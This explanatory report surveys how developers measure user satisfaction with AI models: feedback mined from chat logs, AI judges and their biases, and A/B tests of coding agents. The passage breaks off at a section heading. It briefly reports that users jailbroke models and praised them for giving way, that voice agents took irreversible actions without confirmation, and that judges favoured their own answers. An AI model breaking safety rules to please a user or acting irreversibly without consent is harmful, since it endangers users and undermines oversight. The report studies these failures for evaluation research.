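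Changes in what people ask for can also change the average rating. National Review quotes researchers who found that ChatGPT users rate "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, more highly than other kinds. The researchers also found that "Asking" is growing faster than "Doing", where users want the model to carry out a task. Average ratings could therefore rise even if the model doesn't improve.

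### Finding feedback in what users write

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, set out five categories of feedback that later studies have reused. After the kettle refund, a customer's message in each category might look like this:

- Rephrasing: "I'd like my money back for the lamp order."
- Correction with the right answer: "No, it was the lamp that broke."
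- Correction without the right answer: "That's wrong."
- Request for clarification: "Are you sure that was the right order?"
- Praise: "Great, thank you!"

The first four count as negative. A correction that includes the right answer is the most useful to a developer because it states what the reply should have been. A request for clarification is the mildest, since the reply may have been broadly right but incomplete.

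To find such passages automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model a conversation and the five definitions, each with a short example. The model had to copy out the user's words that contained feedback and name the category, or answer that there was none. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in a user's message, to guard against invented quotations.

The definitions were essential. Without them, when asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the ones a person had marked. It often picked the user's original request, which can't be a reaction to the assistant's work. Asking the model to rate its confidence did not help either, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its findings.

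The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. One of the researchers read the first 300 that had more than one exchange, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. About a third of these (77) contained feedback. There were 101 cases: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections that gave the right answer, 13 corrections that didn't, and 9 instances of praise.

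The model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the hand-marked ones. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was about 58%. It put only 38 in the right category. Some of the mismatches were debatable. One user asked how the model worked, got a general reply, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question.

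The method produced 173,859 passages from the whole collection. If its precision stayed at 43%, a careful reader would accept about 75,000 of them. Negative cases outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. The researchers think this is because correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use.

They also found that small models improved when trained on the praised replies. Their extraction model, Mixtral-8x7B, is well out of date, but the approach is still used. More recent prompts extract more detail. The one in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) allows several labels per message, so a message can be labeled both a complaint and a request for a new answer. The one in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) also turns the user's feedback into rules for answering the original request better.

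### When users complain and what their complaints can teach

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extended the use of the five categories by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Most of the conversations came from LMSYS, where people often go to test models, and 34 came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

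From the fifth message on, 24 of 25 user messages in the LMSYS sample and 85 of 86 in the WildChat sample contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary use, partly because the LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Users who get what they want also tend to stop writing, so those who reach a fifth message are disproportionately people with a problem. Nam and colleagues saw the same pattern at Google, where conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four.

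Automatic detection was still hard. Given a new prompt with worked examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback when it labeled whole conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback.

Liu and colleagues then looked for causes of the complaints. Refusals seem an unlikely cause, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Poor requests may explain some of the complaints. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 on a measure of prompt quality, which covers factors such as specificity, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests. There was no such difference in WildChat.

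Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and some users were thanking the model for answering something it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaking attempts, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules and encourages it when it gives way. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would therefore sometimes reward the assistant for breaking its safety rules.

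The complaints looked more promising as a way to improve models, and Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the complaints was useful. They took requests whose first reply had drawn a complaint and got new replies from GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs. In one condition it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first reply and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new replies from each condition, paired with the original requests.

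GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the purpose. WildBench has 1,024 harder requests from real users, about five times as long on average, and the researchers used a random 500. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a benchmark:

| Logs and trained model | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
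| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four MTBench comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered the score every time, in one case by more than a third.

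Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra information may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may less closely follow WildBench requests, which spell out what the user wants.

Another of their results favours the second explanation. They used a reward model, a program trained to score replies as people would, to compare the two kinds of new reply on LMSYS requests. The reply written with the complaint scored higher in 48% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was given the original request alone. Many of these replies therefore suited the person who had complained but looked worse as answers to the request alone. For example, if someone asks for a summary and then complains that it should have been in French, training a model to answer the first message in French teaches it to do something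 that message didn't ask for. Long, precise questions don't leave room for guesses about what the person wants in the way that short, vague ones do.

Automated judges assigned all of these grades. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such judges hide the value of feedback.

### Estimating satisfaction from a whole transcript

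A developer may want a single score for each conversation, including those with no rating. Lin and colleagues built a method for this called SPUR, which learns from a few hundred rated conversations.

First, GPT-4 reads conversations that ended in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Second, it condenses these reasons, a batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. Third, it checks a new conversation against all 20 signs. Each sign that is present gets 1 to 10 points for how much it probably affected the user's overall view, and each absent sign gets 0. The final score is

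R = (sum of satisfaction points) − (sum of dissatisfaction points)

If a user thanks the assistant (8 points) and asks an interested follow-up question (5 points) but had to repeat the first request (−6 points), the score would be 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 on a scale from −100 to 100.

On Bing Copilot, SPUR reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the learned signs. The signs did not carry over well to other products. On conversations with a booking chatbot, F1 was 20.8% higher with signs learned from that chatbot's own users than with those learned from Bing Copilot.

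SPUR's labels for Bing Copilot are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it learns to predict how the users who leave ratings would have rated a conversation. If those users differ from the majority who don't, scoring every conversation with SPUR applies their bias to the whole log. The scores will look more representative than the ratings but may not be.

*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports that SPUR also does relatively poorly at judging single messages, probably because it was designed for whole conversations. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) still includes a SPUR-style rubric among its baselines.

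### What a follow-up or an exit means

The methods so far disagree about what some common behaviours mean. *BoRP* (2026), which scores how far users accept an assistant's answers on a five-point scale, adds a third set of rules:

| What the user does | Favourable or neutral reading | Unfavourable reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politely corrects the assistant | Satisfaction (Lin and colleagues) | Negative feedback (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) |
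| Asks a further question about the answer | Acceptance (*BoRP*) | Negative feedback, if the answer should have covered it (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) |
| Changes the subject abruptly | Neutral (*BoRP*) | Dissatisfaction (Lin and colleagues) |

A follow-up question can mean that the user found the answer interesting, or that it left out something they needed. The taxonomy in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by classifying each message only by its relation to the previous task. The user may extend the task, retry it, revise it, ask for a variant, or start something new. Of these, only a retry is a fairly clear sign of failure.

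These choices can greatly affect the results. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about 7 to 1 in Google's logs and 15 to 1 in LMSYS. Yet eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that positive follow-ups on ChatGPT were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025. The users, tasks and models all differ, so the definitions may not be the main cause of the gap. But a classifier that counts an interested question as positive will label many more messages positive than one that requires a thank-you.

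A user's departure is even harder to interpret. A programmer who stops replying may have pasted the code into a project, or may have given up and written it by hand. Lin and colleagues treat an abrupt ending with the request unmet as a sign of dissatisfaction and, for the booking chatbot, a polite farewell as a sign of satisfaction. Neither rule would catch the kettle refund if the customer says thank you before leaving.

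User behavior on search engines is also hard to interpret. Designers have long treated a visit of more than 30 seconds to a linked page as a sign that the page was useful. But when an AI overview, a generated summary, appears above the search results, a long visit to a page below it could mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it was good enough to make the user curious about something else.

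To see how well such behaviour predicts satisfaction, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine where users had rated the overview from 1 to 5. They compared several predictors with the users' own ratings:

| Predictor | Correlation with users' ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Automated check that the overview is faithful to its sources | 0.03 to 0.08 |
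| Fixed rule about clicks and new searches | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule about time spent on pages | 0.29 |
| Automated score for how well the overview addresses the question | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Language model trained to interpret each action in context | 0.46 |

The trained model received the search, the overview and the text of the pages the user opened, and had to infer what each action implied before predicting a rating. It predicted ratings better than any fixed rule, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale. They are too inaccurate to judge a single session, though they may help estimate averages over many. The ratings came from users who chose to answer a pop-up question, so the model may also reproduce those users' biases.

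Faithfulness can be important despite its very low figures. Most users won't check an overview against its sources, so an unfaithful one can still satisfy them. Nam and colleagues make the same point about code, where a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

People also differ in how they show satisfaction. Some correct an assistant constantly and are still happy with it, while others leave at the first mistake. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, therefore builds a separate satisfaction scale for each user from 50 replies that the user has rated. It uses a language model to infer what a correction, a change of direction or a cooler tone means for that person. The method needs many ratings from the same user, which few products have.

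### Faulty answers and personal preferences

Even a clear complaint does not always show that the answer was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Under the usual categories, this counts as a correction with the right answer, but the first recipe may have been good. A complaint that the recipe omitted the cooking time would be different, because almost everyone who asked the same question would want that fixed.

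To separate the two, the researchers used a language model to check whether each complaint contained something that should apply to all future users with the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as meeting this test. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. The other 52% of complaints may include passages that the extraction step wrongly marked as feedback, as well as preferences. Still, a developer who counted every complaint in these logs as a fault could overstate the number of faulty answers about twofold.

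Changing the assistant to fix a faulty answer benefits all users. But if the developer treats one user's preference for vegan food as a fault, everyone starts getting vegan recipes. It is more useful for the assistant to remember that user's preference, or to ask about diet before suggesting a meal.

Many complaints are hard to classify as errors or preferences without more context. In *WildFeedback* (2024), annotators put about half of the signs of dissatisfaction in real chats under "Revision", and people ask for revisions both when an answer is wrong and when they would like it different. The user's earlier messages can show which it is. For example, a customer who asks for store credit after the refund has gone through is expressing a preference, unless their first message had already asked for store credit, in which case the agent made an error.

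## Controlled tests of AI judges against user complaints

A complaint can only guide improvement if someone can tell whether a new answer has fixed the fault. Developers often leave that check to an AI judge. Liu and colleagues used AI judges and found that answers rewritten in response to complaints often scored lower than the originals, which seemed to show that logged feedback is too noisy to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) suspected that the judges were wrong instead, so they planted faults in answers and tested the judges on them.

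### Planting faults and repairing them

The experiment began with 500 hard requests from real users, such as programming and mathematics problems, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, made four faulty copies of each answer, changing as little as possible:

- Reversed cause: higher interest rates lead to inflation, when the original had inflation leading to higher rates.
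- Missing detail: a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses that condition and deletes every account.
- Swapped name: the instructions tell a programmer to load the wrong software library.
- Reversed logic: an installation may go ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

People checked a sample of 64 of the 2,000 faulty answers and confirmed that 92% of the sample were clearly wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three versions of a hurried user's complaint about each fault. The most detailed gave the correction, the next only pointed to the problem, and the vaguest amounted to "Nope."

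Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the detailed complaint and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the detailed complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it.

In a parallel test, the same models revised answers that had drawn 1,000 real complaints. An automatic filter had kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question.

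| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

For the smaller model on planted faults, the paper's text gives the figures above, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. By either set of figures, feedback helped the smaller model much more than the larger one.

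Vaguer complaints also helped. When told only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, the smaller model fixed 59.5% of planted faults, ten points above the no-feedback figure in the tables. The larger model gained about three points.

These conditions favoured feedback because the model that wrote the complaints had exact information about the fault, whereas real users can be vague or mistaken.

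### The judge's choice between two revisions

Gemini 3.1 Pro next compared the two revisions of each answer, shown in random order and this time without the complaint, and chose the better one or called a tie. When the larger model had revised answers with planted faults, Gemini chose the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with feedback in 27.2%.

That preference may be justified, because in most pairs both revisions had fixed the fault, and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. The pairs where only the feedback-based revision had fixed the fault are a better test of the judge. The table below shows how often the judge chose the repaired answer in these pairs, counting ties as errors. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how often it chose the feedback-based revision in all other pairs.

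| Faults and revising model | Only the feedback-based revision fixed the fault | All other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, larger model | 54.6% (of 205) | about 24% |
| Planted, smaller model | 80.9% (of 574) | about 39% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 34% (of 215) | about 32% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 54% (of 274) | about 28% |

Repairing a planted fault made the judge about twice as likely to choose the feedback-based revision, so it clearly noticed many of these faults, but it still missed nearly half of those by the larger model. When real users had complained about the larger model's answers, repairing the problem made almost no difference to the judge's choice, and it preferred the unrepaired answer in 63% of pairs.

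Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favoured the more polished revisions. When they had a model classify the changes, revisions made with feedback contained more corrections of fact, completeness and logic relative to changes in tone and formatting. A bias towards the first or second answer can't explain the result, because the order was random and such a bias would only have moved the result towards 50%. A preference for one model's style can't explain it either, because the same model wrote both revisions.

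In a follow-up test, the researchers took the larger model's revisions that had not fixed the fault and revised each again, once with the complaint and once without it. In 123 cases, only the version that used the complaint fixed the fault, and the judge chose that version in 34.2% of them.

The judge did not have this problem when the two answers were otherwise almost identical. It chose o3's original answer over the faulty copy 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of fault. Many of the faults were easy to spot, but the result suggests that a judge can recognise an error and still overlook it when the answers differ in many other ways.

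### Whether a model can judge what it cannot repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also propose, as a deeper cause, that a model is bad at judging faults it could not have fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is not much more capable than Gemini 3 Flash, so if one cannot find a fault without help, the other may well miss it too.

As a test of this, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs written by the smaller model in which only the feedback-based revision had fixed the fault. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same fault without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback.

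The 15.5-point difference supports the idea but doesn't establish it, because some faults may be hard for any model to spot. A more decisive test would compare two equally capable models as judges of faults that only one of them can repair.

The explanation is also incomplete. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 54.4% of the time when judging its own revisions of faults that it had needed feedback to fix, compared with 72.2% when judging the smaller model's revisions. The two sets of faults overlap but are not identical. Still, the 18-point gap suggests that how the competing answer is written matters about as much as whether the judge could have made the repair.

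*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a simple way the link can arise. In its tests, a model graded other models' multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own. It therefore accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or family, and underrated more accurate ones. The Center for AI Safety attributed the inflated scores from its Remote Labor Index judge to a similar weakness.

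If this is right, a stronger judge helps only while it is much more capable than the models it grades. On the smaller model's own revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the smaller model itself. With a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the reviser, the judge chose the repaired answer in 95.2% of the decisive cases. That run used only about 400 faulty answers, and the gain from feedback was six points, so probably only a few dozen cases were decisive.

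Developers can avoid much of the problem by showing the judge the user's complaint when they have it. When shown the complaint, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with people about whether a planted fault was gone (kappa 0.81). It made its poor choices when it had to work out what was wrong without the complaint.

### Why real complaints are harder to test

On real complaints, the same check agreed only weakly with people (kappa 0.24, from 63 cases). This weakens the most striking result, the 34%, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had selected those 215 pairs by labelling only one revision in each as fixing the fault. If many of those labels were wrong, the judge may often have been right to prefer the other answer. The near-identical figures in the table, 34% and 32%, would be expected if the judge ignored repairs, but also if the labels were a poor indicator of which answers were repaired.

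A revision can also address a complaint without improving the answer. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a program's loop should run one more time. A revision that adds the extra pass addresses the complaint but breaks the program. A judge that prefers the other revision is correct, but the experiment would count its choice as an error. Some complaints, such as "That's wrong", don't contain enough information to check whether a revision fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore treat the repair rates on real complaints as an approximation.

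People may not have chosen better either. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions, but the answers were too long and the topics too specialised for this to work. The test with planted faults is therefore the stronger evidence that judges miss repairs, and the test on real complaints adds only modest support.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked judges to predict which outputs users had disliked, which avoided the need to score repairs. They built a research agent that infers a scholar's interests from chosen papers, proposes ways to tailor a report and writes it. The agent did well on automated measures with simulated users. The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while the scientists used the agent.

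Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their objections to the rest included nine common kinds of fault that the automated measures had missed. For example, some inferred profiles included a habit from one paper as if it applied to all of a person's work, and some proposed actions would have narrowed the report too much.

For each kind of fault, the researchers matched every disliked output with two that the same user had liked, and asked four AI judges to tell them apart. They gave the judges the user's papers, a definition of the fault and six worked examples. A program that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. The test might have missed a small advantage, and a judge trained on many more such ratings might do better. But since these judges already had a definition of the fault, a better rubric may not be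 enough when the verdict depends on what a particular person wants.

### Which qualities of a voice agent judges can score

An AI judge may be reliable on some qualities of a conversation and not on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Three trained raters used the same definitions as the judges and spent about half an hour on each case.

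The table gives average scores. The human scores come from the first rater, whom the researchers used as the baseline. Each pair of judge scores lists GPT-4.1 first.

| Quality | Telecom: human | Telecom: judges | Retail: human | Retail: judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn efficiency (fewest turns needed, divided by turns taken) | 0.88 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Share of necessary clarifying questions that the agent asked | 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97, 0.99 |
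| Accuracy on details such as order numbers | 0.84 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38, 0.44 |
| Share of irreversible actions taken only after the user confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51, 0.43 |
| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42, 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88, 2.02 |

The AI judges' scores were close to the human scores on turn efficiency and clarifying questions in both industries, and on accuracy of details in retail. On irreversible actions in telecom, the human score was about five times the judges' score. Singh and colleagues define a high score as meaning a safer agent, so the judges were the harsher graders, although the paper interprets the gap as people being stricter about safety. One possible reason for the gap is that the judges sometimes penalised an agent for correctly passing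 a risky request to a human.

Both the AI judges and the human raters had difficulty measuring how many turns an agent took to recover from an error. Both judges' averages for telecom conversations were below one turn, although a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. The three human raters disagreed with each other, averaging 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns in one set of telecom conversations.

Even the favourable results need some caution. They compare averages, not scores for individual conversations. On the two best qualities, the judges gave nearly full marks almost throughout, which will look accurate whenever the agent performs well. The human scores also have problems. Some raters' averages for clarifying questions exceed 1, which is impossible for a share, and one rater's retail scores are identical for all three versions of the agent. The study gives a useful list of what to check,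 but it doesn't show that a developer can trust any individual score from these judges.

### Judges that agree with people

AI judges did much better in other tests on agents' transcripts, which compared verdicts case by case. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 transcripts of agents operating phone apps. Nine graduate students labelled whether each task had succeeded, with two to four labelling each transcript and discussing any disagreement. Pairs of students initially agreed on 88.4% of labels, and the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a label reached by discussion is less noisy than one person's first opinion, but the judge clearly did well.

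That judge used a simple prompt and 48 screenshots spread across the session, and it generally matched or beat more elaborate designs. Giving judges 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The choice of model also mattered. In the hardest cases, one model tended to reject good work and another tended to accept bad work.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web browser tasks that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The judge writes its rubric from the task before seeing the transcript, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent did. For each criterion, it then finds the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate pass checks for unrequested actions, such as adding a warranty to an order.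 The judge passed 1% to 8% of failed tasks, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges.

People were essential to building the judge. An expert spent three weeks on 32 rounds of changes, checking each against human labels, and raised kappa from near zero to about 0.7. An AI research agent starting from scratch reached about 0.55. The expert also had to decide what a reasonable user would accept. Rosset and colleagues assume, for instance, that someone who asks for a restaurant booking through one website wouldn't mind getting it through another, though some users would mind.

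Explicit criteria also help AI judges evaluate phone tasks. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge given a list of requirements agreed with people on whether the task had succeeded in 97.0% of 100 sampled transcripts (kappa 0.94). *iOSWorld* (2026) reports a kappa of at least 0.64 between its judge and each of four annotators.

Agreement is much lower, including between people, on which conversation a user would find more satisfying. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), AI judges agreed with individual annotators 59.0% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed only 47.4% of the time. Part of the difference comes from ties, which annotators chose in 22% of ratings and AI judges rarely chose. The annotators were guessing at someone else's satisfaction, so neither figure measures how well people or AI judges predict what the actual user would say.

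A judge that is right about most transcripts may still be unable to pick the better of two similar agents, which is usually the comparison a developer faces when deciding whether to release a new version. Bodhwani and colleagues had a judge rank 25 agents using the tool calls and the customer's goal. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the agents' verified success. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, it chose the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were far apart. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the scores were too close roughly halved the error rate on the remaining pairs.

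### Order, length and tone

Researchers have long known that irrelevant features of an answer can sway AI judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to see how far newer models have improved. They counted as bias only the verdict changes beyond those that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again. If a judge changes 4% of its verdicts on a repeat and 10% when the answers swap places, the bias is 6 percentage points.

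By this measure, the order of the answers swayed the 2024 judges by 37 and 21 points and the 2026 judges by at most 6. Some newer decision models, which return a probability instead of a written verdict, are far cheaper to run but still show order biases of up to 24 points. Showing these models the answers in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias but doubles the cost.

The effect of length has partly reversed, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers but the 2026 judges rate them lower. An older test missed this bias because it padded only the worse answer, which makes a judge biased against padding look accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, all five 2026 judges showed a bias.

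Other measurements of length bias vary with the test and the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges using one rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images, which developers need for evaluating agents that operate a screen, can strongly favour wordy answers.

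Tone and citations can still mislead AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote correct answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and found that this could lead even the newest judges to reject the better answer. An invented citation could do the same. Across the padding and tone tests, the 2026 judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear and an implausible source is a good reason for doubt.

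### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so a high rate of self-selection doesn't prove bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the judge favours its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Without that comparison, uncertainty on hard questions can look like self-preference.

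*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Neither hiding which model wrote each answer nor removing the rubric did much to reduce this bias.

Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar pattern with customer-service agents. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8's scores and GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points larger, on a seven-point scale, for Claude agents than for others. This comparison can't show whether Opus scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. The overall ranking of agents barely changed, but 0.75 points could easily move an agent above a fixed pass mark. The researchers recommend setting such thresholds with a judge from a different developer.

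## Field experiments that compare agents by user ratings

When two versions of an agent are too similar for an AI judge to rank reliably, the developer can run both at once and compare their user ratings. This takes many sessions because few users leave a rating, so researchers have tried to reduce the number of sessions needed by predicting the missing ratings.

### Sample sizes for A/B tests

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns each new session to one of two versions of the agent and compares results such as the share of ratings that are thumbs-down. Random assignment gives both versions the same mix of users and tasks, apart from chance. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, the change to the agent caused the difference, though it may only have changed who leaves a rating.

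A common rule of thumb gives the number of ratings that each version needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average of the two thumbs-down rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* when it exists.

Suppose a new version raises thumbs-down from 10% to 12% of ratings. Then *p* is 0.11, *d* is 0.02, and each version needs about 3,900 ratings. If users rate 5% of sessions, that means 78,000 sessions per version. With 10,000 sessions a day split between the two versions, the experiment would take more than two weeks. Smaller changes are much harder to detect because the formula squares the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 ratings, or 300,000 sessions, per version.

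Counting thumbs-down per session is safer when a new version might change who rates, but it doesn't speed up the test. The two rates become 0.5% and 0.6% of sessions, and the formula gives about 87,500 sessions per version.

### The OpenHands experiments

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ran A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with a method they call PULSE. The tests covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, most of whom wanted to fix bugs or write programs from scratch. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window displayed a prompt to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars. When a user rated several pieces of work in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings. They report 1,747 rated sessions, about 5% of the total, with a mean of 4.07 stars.

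The low ratings seem to reflect real problems in the sessions. The researchers read 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated failures, such as failing tests and missing software, and users grew more frustrated as they tried to recover. Ratings were also slightly higher when the agent pushed code (uploaded its changes to the project's shared copy), with a correlation of only 0.12.

Three case studies covered four tests:

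- Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4, and later Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5.
- Planning: on complex tasks, the agent wrote a task list, showed it to the user and updated it as work progressed.
- Memory: the agent summarised the older part of a long session after 80 steps instead of 120, which saves about half a cent per step.

Each test ran for two to three weeks, and the researchers compared 150 ratings per version. The table shows the change in satisfaction in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The figures in the last column also use predicted ratings for the unrated sessions, obtained by a method described below.

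| Change | Ratings alone | With predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing a plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly larger effects for the two model tests, 5.86 and −7.83. Five points is roughly a fifth of a star on a five-star scale.

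With ratings alone, only the drop from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 is statistically significant. The intervals are so wide that the tests could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 11 points. Detecting a planning effect of 3.1 points with the usual 80% chance would have required about 1,000 ratings, or 20,000 sessions, per version. The memory result doesn't show that the cheaper setting was harmless, because its interval includes losses of more than four points.

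### Behaviour that pointed the other way

In the rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 instead of 19.2, and the agent pushed code in 45% of sessions instead of 61%. Chen and colleagues interpret the shorter sessions as a sign that users gave up.

But sessions with a visible plan were just as short, at 13.2 messages, and their ratings went up. (The main text describes planning as increasing the number of messages, which contradicts the appendix.) A shorter session may mean that the user gave up or that the agent needed less correcting, and we can't tell which from the message count.

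The fault counts were even more misleading. GPT-5-mini read the users' messages and marked seven kinds of fault, such as misunderstanding the request or leaving the work unfinished. It marked all seven less often for GPT-5 than for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 appeared to misunderstand the user in 18% of sessions, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4, and to leave work unfinished in 35%, compared with 46%. A developer who relied on these counts would have chosen GPT-5, the version that users rated lower. This is probably because GPT-5-mini judged only from the users' messages, and people who leave early write fewer complaints.

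### Predicting the missing ratings

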